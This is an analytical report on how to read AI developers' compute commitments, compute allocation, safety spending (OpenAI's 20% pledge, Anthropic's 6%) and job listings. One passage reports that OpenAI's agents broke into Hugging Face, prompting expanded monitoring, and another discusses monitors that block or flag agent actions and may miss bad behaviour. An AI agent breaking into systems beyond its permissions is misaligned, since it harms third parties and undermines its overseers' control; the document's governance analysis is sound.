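The cash flow statement shows money entering and leaving the company. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half and that its capital expenditure was $482 million. Microsoft spent that much on property and equipment every day and a half, on average, in the year to June 2026.

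Anthropic rents its computing power, so its capital expenditure alone understates how much it is investing in computing. When a cloud company buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase counts as the cloud company's capital expenditure, while Anthropic records an operating cost. If a contract gives Anthropic control over particular chips or a particular building, accountants usually treat it as a lease. A lease longer than a year goes on the balance sheet, but only once Anthropic can start using the asset. Until then, the lease appears only in the notes to the accounts.

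The figures below come from Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

| Where to look | Anthropic's figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Income statement: compute and infrastructure | $8.9 billion, first half of 2026 | Bills for future years |
| Cash flow statement: capital expenditure | $482 million, first half of 2026 | Nearly all rented capacity |
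| Lease note: signed but not yet started | $321.4 billion at June 30 | Cloud contracts that do not count as leases |
| Commitments note: fixed or minimum purchases | $265.6 billion at June 30 | Spending above the minimum |
| Later events: new or amended agreements | About $245 billion after June 30 | Anything still under negotiation |

At the end of 2025, purchase commitments were $54.6 billion and leases that had not yet started were about $50.2 billion. Over the next six months, the commitments grew about fivefold and the leases about sixfold, while capital expenditure stayed very small.

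### Adding up the commitments

Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, so journalists worked out their own.

| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing contracts |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* | $417 billion of compute agreements, plus an estimate of $125–150 billion for Google's TPU chips in 2028–2031 |
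| $630 billion | Tully | Seven service agreements and equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | The cloud contracts plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Downing; Mowshowitz | A broad count of chip and cloud contracts |

Kahn's $475 billion includes $389.9 billion for SpaceXAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Adding $125.2 billion of chip rent and the top of the TPU estimate to the $475 billion gives $750.2 billion, which is probably where the larger figure comes from. Forlini dates the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, but this must be a mistake if the notes showed only about $105 billion of purchases and unstarted leases then. The last three rows of the earlier table add up to $832 billion, but they overlap, so a total of around $800 billion is plausible.

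Anthropic later supplied the missing figure as $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10. It left the TPU estimate out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on how much capacity is delivered and at what price. Adding the estimate would bring the total above $1 trillion.

Readers can infer more about strategy from the payment dates than from the total. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

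These dates allow a rough test of a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said in December 2025 that the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay its bills if demand disappointed. Third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year, and the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could pay the next year's $70.7 billion. But from October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by more than 70% to cover them, before salaries or any other cost. Amodei's statement can be true only if his low-growth scenario includes a lot of growth, or if Anthropic is prepared to draw on its savings and borrow.

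### Renting chips without a cloud company

Anthropic now also arranges some of its own data centres, under the name Anthropic Direct. Outside companies provide and run the buildings, while Anthropic chooses the chips. Tully says Anthropic buys chips in some cases, whereas Global Data Center Hub says it leases them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Much of the programme therefore seems to be leasing, although Anthropic expects capital spending to grow too.

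If Anthropic starts to buy what it used to rent, its capital expenditure could jump even though its priorities have not changed. An accounting change had the opposite effect at Microsoft in July 2026, lowering its capital expenditure forecast. To compare years fairly, an analyst should look at capital expenditure, cloud bills and lease payments together.

Contract length is also informative. Anthropic says it aims "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Some of its power and data centre contracts last 20 years, but its chip leases from the chip designer Broadcom last five. It uses four families of chips, and a building can outlast several generations of them. A 20-year contract therefore suggests that Anthropic is confident demand for AI will last, but it doesn't show which chips the company prefers or whether it will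 use the building for research or for customers.

It also matters who loses money if the plan fails. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay its chip rent, according to contracts attached to the S-1 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The 9% interest compounds, so if Anthropic postponed $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.54 billion. Epoch AI, a research group, also describes debt from outside lenders, with roughly $35 billion for buying TPU systems and $15.2 billion for building data centres. Broadcom conditionally supports much of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google supports the building loans if Fluidstack, which operates the sites, stops paying rent.

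Anthropic still owes the money, but suppliers and lenders would bear some of any loss. A contract is a costly signal only to the extent that the signer would bear the loss, so an analyst should give $1 billion of supported rent less weight than $1 billion that Anthropic has already paid in cash.

### Developers inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab pose the opposite problem, because their parent companies' spending covers much more than the labs. Google's data centres also serve cloud customers, search and YouTube. Meta's also run the software that selects posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Google's parent, Alphabet, reports some shared AI research under "Alphabet-level activities", but combines it with other central costs. Meta includes its AI lab in the same segment as its social networks. Neither company's segment accounts show its lab's share of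 capital expenditure.

Analysts therefore estimate how much computing power each lab uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google was running the equivalent of about 4 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The other half covers DeepMind and internal uses such as recommending videos. But the cloud half also includes running DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, which should count toward DeepMind's total.

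Let *N* be the share of Google's total used for internal work unrelated to DeepMind, and *S* the share used to serve DeepMind's models through the cloud business. Then:

DeepMind's share = 50% − *N* + *S*

DeepMind uses more than half of the total only if *S* is larger than *N*. Epoch's author guesses that *S* is smaller. If *N* were 15% and *S* were 10%, DeepMind would have 45%, or 1.8 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than Epoch's estimate of 1.7 million for OpenAI. If *N* were 20% and *S* were 5%, DeepMind would have 35%, or 1.4 million, which is less than OpenAI. Google has much more computing power than OpenAI, but nobody outside Google can be sure whether DeepMind does.

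Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents, and according to outside estimates in mid-2025, it was using roughly half of its computing power for advanced AI and half for recommendations. That split would have given its AI lab about 1.15 million, but the lab would have needed 74% of Meta's total to match OpenAI. Meta turned sharply towards advanced AI in late 2025, so the lab's share may since have risen. Meta also began renting computing power from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, so its capital expenditure, like Anthropic's, misses part of what it uses. An analyst who credited all of Meta's capital expenditure to its AI lab would overcount by including recommendations and undercount by leaving out rented computing power, and would have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

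### The ladder of commitment

Published figures for AI spending range from aspirations to money already spent. A reader can rank them by how much the developer would lose by backing out.

| Rung | Cost of backing out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Embarrassment | A planned data centre with no signed contracts |
| Letter of intent | Usually little more, because the main terms do not bind | Nvidia's 2025 letter to invest in OpenAI |
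| Cancellable contract | Payments until the notice period ends, and any exit fee | Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI |
| Non-cancellable contract | The agreed minimum, if the supplier delivers | Anthropic's agreement with Amazon |
| Cash paid | Everything except the resale value | Anthropic's $482 million of capital expenditure |

Microsoft's retreat in 2025 followed this order: it dropped far more capacity under non-binding agreements than under actual leases.

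The maximum value of a company's purchase commitments can be about $100 billion more than the amount it is bound to pay. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, compared the contracts in Anthropic's S-1. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029 to SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after January 2027 for one agreement and after March 2027 for another. The full service costs about $3.1 billion a month and was due to be running by December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from that December onwards.

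SpaceXAI has the same flexibility and could take the chips back. A developer that relied on them for its most important work would probably want a firmer contract, so the terms fit a plan to cover a temporary shortage.

The three biggest cloud contracts are much firmer. Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it uses less. It can leave a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that the suppliers still have to deliver. Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft contract for which the capacity never arrives, so it may not end up paying the full amount even of a non-cancellable contract.

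Of Tully's $630 billion, 70% was non-cancellable, which comes to $441 billion. The SpaceXAI agreements probably account for most of the rest.

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that a CoreWeave deal with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of the company's SEC filings. The contract may be real, but outsiders cannot check its terms, so it is weaker evidence than the contracts described in the S-1.

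### OpenAI's headline figures

OpenAI's best-known investment figures reflect different levels of commitment. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. In September, OpenAI put the planned investment at more than $400 billion over three years and said its agreement with Oracle was worth more than $300 billion over five years. Oracle's reported backlog had just risen by about that much, and accounting rules let a supplier count only what it can enforce, so a large part of the plan had apparently become a firm contract in eight months.

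By then, Oracle was already operating Stargate's first buildings in Texas. Other parts of the project were still easy to drop. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had given up a plan to expand the Texas site. By 2026, "Stargate" covered working data centres, signed contracts and plans that could still change, and the $500 billion was never a single commitment that OpenAI had to pay.

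The Nvidia figure never got beyond a letter of intent. In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Two months later, Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements". In February 2026, OpenAI announced that Nvidia would instead invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that investing the full $100 billion was probably "not in the cards". Counting the full $100 billion as committed money would have overstated the investment by $70 billion, although the smaller investment shows that Nvidia's interest was real.

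The $1.4 trillion figure combines different levels of commitment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about that amount over eight years. OpenAI had announced cloud deals of roughly $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and $22 billion with CoreWeave, which add up to about $610 billion, less than half of the total. Much of the remainder depended on chip deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which the companies had described in gigawatts and would carry out over several years. Some of those chips could end up in data centres already included in the cloud deals, so adding all the deals together risks counting them twice.

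In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. This figure covers a different period from the earlier $1.4 trillion, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has abandoned its original plan, although many people saw it as a retreat. If OpenAI spent $600 billion by the end of 2030, it could still reach $1.4 trillion by spending about $270 billion a year for the next three years. The lower figure does make the original plan look less likely.

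The most solid figures are for actual spending. According to media reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The 2026 figure is only about 4% of the $1.4 trillion headline total, but it is about three times the 2025 figure. An analyst who dismissed the headline total as empty talk would miss that growth. If OpenAI published a prospectus, the notes on leases and commitments would show how much of the $1.4 trillion it must pay whatever happens.

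## Estimating how computing power is divided, and what share goes to safety

A prospectus shows what a developer pays for compute but contains little information about how the developer uses it. An analyst who wants to infer priorities from compute therefore has to estimate how the developer divides it.

### What each share could mean

Developers use compute to test ideas in experiments before a large training run, to train the model they release, and to answer customers' questions, which takes more compute as customers ask more. They also use it for safety work, which includes studying what happens inside a model, testing it for dangerous abilities and monitoring it in use. Some compute goes to generating artificial training data and training models they never release, and some chips sit idle.

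A large share for any of these uses suggests a priority, but it can have a duller explanation.

| Use | What a large share suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | The developer is searching for new methods | It runs experiments inefficiently, or its next big run has not started |
| Final training runs | It wants a stronger model soon and knows how to build one | It copied methods that others had tested |
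| Serving customers | It puts revenue or reach first | Its models are expensive to run |
| Safety work | It takes the risks seriously | It defines safety broadly |

Experiments can also use more compute because ideas now take more of it to test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took a lot of compute to develop, the amount doubled each year.

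### OpenAI in 2024

The best-known estimate of how a developer divides its computing power comes from Epoch AI. Epoch started from press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. These put the year's spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years", as accountants do with an asset that lasts. Epoch guessed this meant two years, so OpenAI would have spent $2 billion on research during 2024. Since outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch added the two to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

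The next step was to estimate how much of the $5 billion went on final training runs. Epoch counted models released between about April 2024 and March 2025, because a company pays for training some months before it releases the result. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, and its cost is a simple product:

cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Epoch estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that each chip cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $346 million. The other models cost much less, and all the final runs together came to about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending.

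On these figures, OpenAI spent 7% of its 2024 compute budget on final training runs, two-thirds on other R&D and just over a quarter on serving models to users. OpenAI calls itself a research and deployment company, and its R&D used almost three times as much compute as deployment that year.

The guess about accounting has little effect on the 9.6%. If OpenAI had not spread the research cost at all, R&D would have been $4 billion and the final runs would have made up 12% of it. If it had spread the cost over three years, the share would have been 8%.

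The estimate for GPT-4.5 matters much more. That one run would have cost $1.19 billion, or 24% of R&D, with the highest values for chips, days and price, and $130 million with the lowest. The choice of dates matters too, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If Epoch had counted only models released by December 2024, the share for final runs would have fallen below 3%. Final runs remain a minority of R&D in every case, but an analyst shouldn't read much into a change from, say, 10% one year to 15% the next.

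The investor documents also relied on projections for the last three months of 2024. Epoch checked their figures against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. A serving cost of $1.8 billion would leave a margin of about 50%, which is plausible. But the $1.8 billion covers only OpenAI's own bill. It probably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and so understates the compute used to serve those models.

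### MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI in 2024 might have been unusual. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these filings to repeat Epoch's estimate. For the final runs, they converted the number of arithmetic operations in each model's training into dollars:

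cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 25% utilisation, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second takes 2.2 million chip-hours and, at $2 per chip-hour, costs $4.5 million. At 15% utilisation, the same run costs $7.5 million.

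MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. So three companies of very different sizes, in two countries, all used most of their R&D compute for work other than final runs. An analyst who knows only the cost of a final run will greatly underestimate what it took to develop the model. DeepSeek's famously low training cost, for example, covered only the final run.

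The difference between MiniMax and the other two is much less certain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the final-run share of R&D drops to about 12%, but this is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments for those models.

The R&D total is uncertain. A separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for only nine of the same twelve months. If MiniMax spent at that rate for all twelve months, the total would be $189 million and the share about 17%. The two accounts may count different costs.

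Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The range is 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Halving the utilisation doubles the cost, so the cost estimate depends on which range they used.

An activity's share of spending is also different from its share of computation, because chips sit idle between experiments, whereas engineers work hard to keep them busy during a final run. If final runs took 10% of spending and reached 30% utilisation, while everything else reached 15%, final runs would perform 18% of the operations.

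Denain and Wu tested the idea that a company behind the leaders should spend a larger share on final runs, because it can learn from them which methods work and so needs fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which would be one way of learning from a leader. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The idea remains open because the comparison covers only three companies and the ranges are so wide.

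### Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI again relied on press reports, which put spending on training at $4.1 billion, revenue at $4.5 billion and gross margin at 40%. Epoch treated the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of serving customers.

Serving took less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill in Anthropic's S-1 for the first half of 2026, according to Downing.

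| Developer | Period | R&D share of compute | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | Most | Less than a third |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | 5% |

Z.ai's 95% shows that a share can be misleading by itself. The company had revenue of only $27 million in those six months and may well have wanted more customers to serve.

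Anthropic's figures are more informative because Anthropic says it had more demand than it could serve. It could therefore have earned money with the chips it used for research, yet it still used most of its compute for R&D. The cost of serving customers also fell, from 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 to at most 18 cents in the first half of 2026.

This is good evidence that Anthropic puts its future models ahead of immediate sales. A company that cared only about profit might make the same choice if it expected the next model to sell better, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic puts research ahead of money. The comparison between years is also rough, because the 2025 figures come from press reports and the 2026 figures from a filing, and the two may classify some costs differently. The cost of serving free users, for example, could count as marketing.

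### OpenAI's promise of 20%

None of these estimates separates safety work from the rest of R&D. For that, outsiders depend on what developers choose to tell them.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over the following four years. It called the team its main research bet, but said it expected "many teams to contribute".

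Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike had already complained publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

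OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. That summer, it told a group of US senators in a letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team's. It described the commitment as at least 20% of the compute it had secured, over a "multi-year period", and said it was still keeping it, but gave no amounts.

Both accounts could be accurate. The team may have received very little while other safety work received more, and the four years don't end until July 2027. The original wording about many teams also partly supports OpenAI's reading. But in the announcement, OpenAI promised the compute for a specific problem, controlling superintelligent systems, whereas the letter used the term "AI safety", which could include testing a current chatbot for harmful answers. When Leike left, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said OpenAI would emphasize testing models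 under development more and theoretical work about future ones less. So OpenAI may have changed what it counts as safety work as well as how it describes the promise.

The six sources are also less independent than they seem, because they all knew the same team, and a team that wants more compute will notice every refusal. Leike's statement strengthens their account because he made it under his own name. Several sources said the shortage of compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence, but another said it dated from the start. If it did get worse then, the refusals partly reflect a quarrel among executives and are weaker evidence of what the company wanted.

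### How much compute was 20%?

The team didn't know how much compute OpenAI had promised them. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1–2% for three years with most of it in the fourth. Many outsiders assumed that OpenAI would give safety a fifth of all its compute, even as the total grew, which would have been more generous than any of these.

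The difference is large because OpenAI was growing so fast. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending grows about threefold a year. If OpenAI's compute in July 2023 counts as one unit a year, then at that rate it would use 1, 3, 9 and 27 units over the four years, or 40 in total. A fifth of all that compute would be 8 units, a fifth of the original compute each year would total 0.8 units, and 5% of the original compute each year would total 0.2 units.

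The table gives each promise as a share of all the compute OpenAI would use over the four years.

| Reading of the promise | No growth | Total doubles each year | Total triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of July 2023 compute, every year | 20% | 5.3% | 2% |
| 5% of July 2023 compute, every year | 5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, so tripling implies a rate of about $2.3 billion a year in mid-2023. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI promised a fifth of that once, or about $450 million. If it repeated that amount every year, the total would be $1.8 billion. On the broadest reading, it promised a fifth of all its compute, which for 2024 to 2026 alone is nearly $15 billion. These figures ignore changes in chip prices and assume that "secured" meant compute already in use. If it also included capacity OpenAI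 had reserved but not yet received, the two smaller amounts would be larger.

Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024 also depends on how one reads it. If OpenAI owed 20% of the original compute every year, it was far behind. If it could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, it had not broken the promise, and nobody could prove a breach before 2027. A pledge constrains a developer only if outsiders can tell when it has been broken, and this one had no agreed measure of compliance.

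The Superalignment team's size somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that the compute was never meant for that team alone. The team had about 25 people left at the end, and OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023. If those 25 had received a fifth of the company's compute, each would have had more than seven times as much as each other employee, on average. That would be an odd plan for a team this small, though OpenAI may have planned a much larger one.

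A second 20% figure, easily confused with the first, came out in August 2026. OpenAI had expanded monitoring of its own systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers. OpenAI said that customers wouldn't pay for the monitoring, but it didn't say how much of its compute it was monitoring.

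Still, by a rough calculation from this figure, OpenAI could spend the $450 million required by the narrowest reading of its 2023 promise by monitoring about $2.3 billion of activity, less than 5% of the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026. It could therefore have met that reading through monitoring alone, without giving alignment researchers any more compute. Monitoring helps to control powerful systems, but it also protects OpenAI from another embarrassing break-in, so a developer with little interest in superintelligence might pay for it too.

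### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published its own figure in September 2026, days after Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose compute partly because it shows where developers focus their efforts. Anthropic also called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

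From July 13 to July 20, 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) instead interprets the 12% as safety's share of the compute within AI-driven research. EconoTimes' version is more likely because Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and it would need to know that share to limit it.

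Anthropic called the 6% estimate conservative because it excluded work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute used by safety classifiers, which are programs that check for misuse while customers use Claude. Anthropic also argued that the share understates its safety effort because safety research generally needs less compute than training a frontier model.

That argument is reasonable, because a researcher can spend months studying an existing model, while a single final training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. But a developer that neglected safety could make the same argument. Knowing how often a developer refuses its safety researchers' requests for compute would help to distinguish the two cases. A low share means that safety researchers need little compute if they get all they ask for, but it reflects a choice if managers keep turning them down, as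 Kahn's sources described at OpenAI. Anthropic's 6% would be much more informative alongside the proportion of safety requests that it granted.

A single week is also a short sample. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of compute in an ordinary week and other research uses 94. If a large training run adds 50 units the following week, safety's share falls to 4%, although safety work still uses 6 units. Anthropic chose the week and did the classification itself, though it plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. The 6% figure is more credible because it is unflattering for a company known for its concern about safety. A company that wanted only to impress people could have counted more generously or published nothing.

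The 6% is safety's share of R&D compute, not of Anthropic's total compute. If R&D took two-thirds of the total in the first half of 2026 and July's 6% was typical, safety received about 4% of the total, or $360 million in six months. That would be 80% of the $450 million that OpenAI promised over four years, on the narrowest reading of its promise. Anthropic may still spend less on safety than OpenAI, whose compute bill is larger and whose monitoring alone could cost more than $360 million.

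AI-driven research at Anthropic looks about twice as large when the company counts tasks as when it counts compute. To measure how much research AI performs, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records and internal messages in July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it AI was doing. By August, AI was leading about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Safety's share could differ just as much depending on whether tasks or compute are counted, and either measure could give the larger figure.

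### Counting people and papers

Staff numbers are a useful check on compute figures, because a safety team may need many researchers and few chips. The Superalignment team's 25 people were about 3% of OpenAI's workforce in late 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune in August of that year that about 16 people there were working on long-term AI risks, down from about 30. OpenAI was hiring quickly at the time, so their share of the workforce must have fallen by even more.

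But headcounts depend heavily on labels. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, the team's headcount went from 25 to zero, but the company said it was moving the remaining members to other teams, where some may have continued the same work. A developer could also raise its safety headcount by renaming its content moderation team as a safety team.

Publ

ication counts are the easiest measure to collect. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2% of all AI research published between 2017 and 2022. Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, or about 31 a year combined.

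The safety share of a company's papers can be a misleading measure of its priorities, because it also depends on which research the company chooses to publish. A developer might publish 100 papers a year, 10 of them on safety, then decide to keep its commercially valuable methods secret and publish only 10 of the other 90. Its safety share would rise from 10% to 50% without any increase in safety research. Developers have become more secretive about how they build their models, so a rising share of safety papers is weak evidence of rising effort.

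Some developers also publish counts of safety activity. In August 2026, Anthropic's systems blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions by AI agents, IT之家 reports. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. These counts show that the monitoring exists and that people review very little of what it flags. But a low number of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss bad behavior.

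### Work that counts as both

Safety effort is hard to measure mainly because much of the work also makes models more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it as a way to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

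Suppose a developer spends 6% of its R&D compute on work that helps only safety, 10% on work that helps both safety and capability, and 84% on work that helps only capability. It could truthfully report a safety share of 6% or 16%, depending on whether it counts the work that helps both. If two developers did identical work and reported different figures, the one reporting 16% would look more careful. Anthropic says it used the stricter rule. OpenAI didn't specify which rule it meant in its letter to the senators. An analyst should try to find both figures for each developer, and shouldn't compare one developer's lower figure with another's higher one.

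Researchers who want to slow AI development have proposed a strict rule for everyone. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err toward counting work as capability, because companies facing a limit on capability research would have a reason to relabel it as safety. But the rule leaves some real safety work out of the safety count, perhaps a great deal at a company whose researchers try to make the next model both safer and better.

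Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that developers should regularly report how they divide their computing power and let independent auditors check the reports. In Larsen and Dean's version, a company would log every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours it took. It would then convert the hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more work per hour. Finally, it would sort the jobs into categories that include serving, safeguard classifiers, capability research, other research and idle time.

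The example report gives 64% of computing power to capability research, 19% to serving models and 4% to research without much effect on capability. These percentages are invented, so an analyst shouldn't quote them as any developer's real split. A real report in this form, published every quarter, would avoid the problem of an unrepresentative week and show whether safety's share was keeping up as the total grew. It would also have settled the argument about OpenAI's 20% pledge within a few months.

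## Reading job advertisements and staff moves

Developers can keep quiet about how they divide their computing power, but they have to tell applicants what a job involves. An inaccurate description attracts the wrong people, so employers and applicants both gain from an honest one. This makes a job advertisement good evidence of what a project involves. It is much weaker evidence that the developer will finish the project, because posting an advertisement costs almost nothing.

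### Collecting and counting listings

An analyst should copy every listing on a developer's careers page on fixed dates, such as the first Monday of each month. Developers take listings down once they have filled a job or changed their minds.

Next, the analyst should remove duplicates. Anthropic (2026) advertised a hardware security job in New York from late March to early May 2026. In June, it advertised a job with the same title in San Francisco, and a jobs site marked that listing as a repost. Anthropic may have failed to fill the first job, or filled it and wanted a second person. One listing can also cover several places. On Anthropic's *Join our team* page, single listings for research fellowships named London, San Francisco, Ontario and remote work in the United States, so counting by place would turn one listing into four. To map AI jobs in China, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese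 AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) split each listing equally among its cities, so a job open in three cities added a third to each.

The analyst then sorts the jobs into categories, and the choice of categories can change the result. Lindsay used Anthropic's Claude Code to sort listings from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, and classed about 40% of those at Anthropic and OpenAI as sales (*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*). For Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI (*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*). The two counts come from different dates, but Lindsay's sales category may also have been broader, since it included marketing and partnerships.

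Lindsay found hardware and chip jobs only at DeepMind, although OpenAI had been developing a chip with Broadcom since 2024. Lindsay also mentioned that OpenAI was hiring camera engineers, so some of its hardware jobs had apparently ended up under another heading. Before reporting that a developer has no jobs of some kind, an analyst should search the full text of its listings for the relevant terms.

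A falling share of job listings, like a falling share of compute for safety, doesn't necessarily mean less activity. The figures below are invented, except for the sales shares and the second-year research share, which match Epoch's figures for Anthropic.

| Type of job | Listings in year 1 | Share | Listings in year 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 60 | 20% | 84 | 12% |
| Sales | 51 | 17% | 217 | 31% |
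| Other | 189 | 63% | 399 | 57% |
| Total | 300 | 100% | 700 | 100% |

Research's share of advertised jobs falls by eight percentage points, even though the developer is advertising 40% more research jobs than before. An analyst needs both counts and shares, because the research count alone doesn't show that the developer added far more sales jobs.

A count on a single day also gives too much weight to jobs that are slow to fill, because

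open listings = new listings per month × months each one stays open

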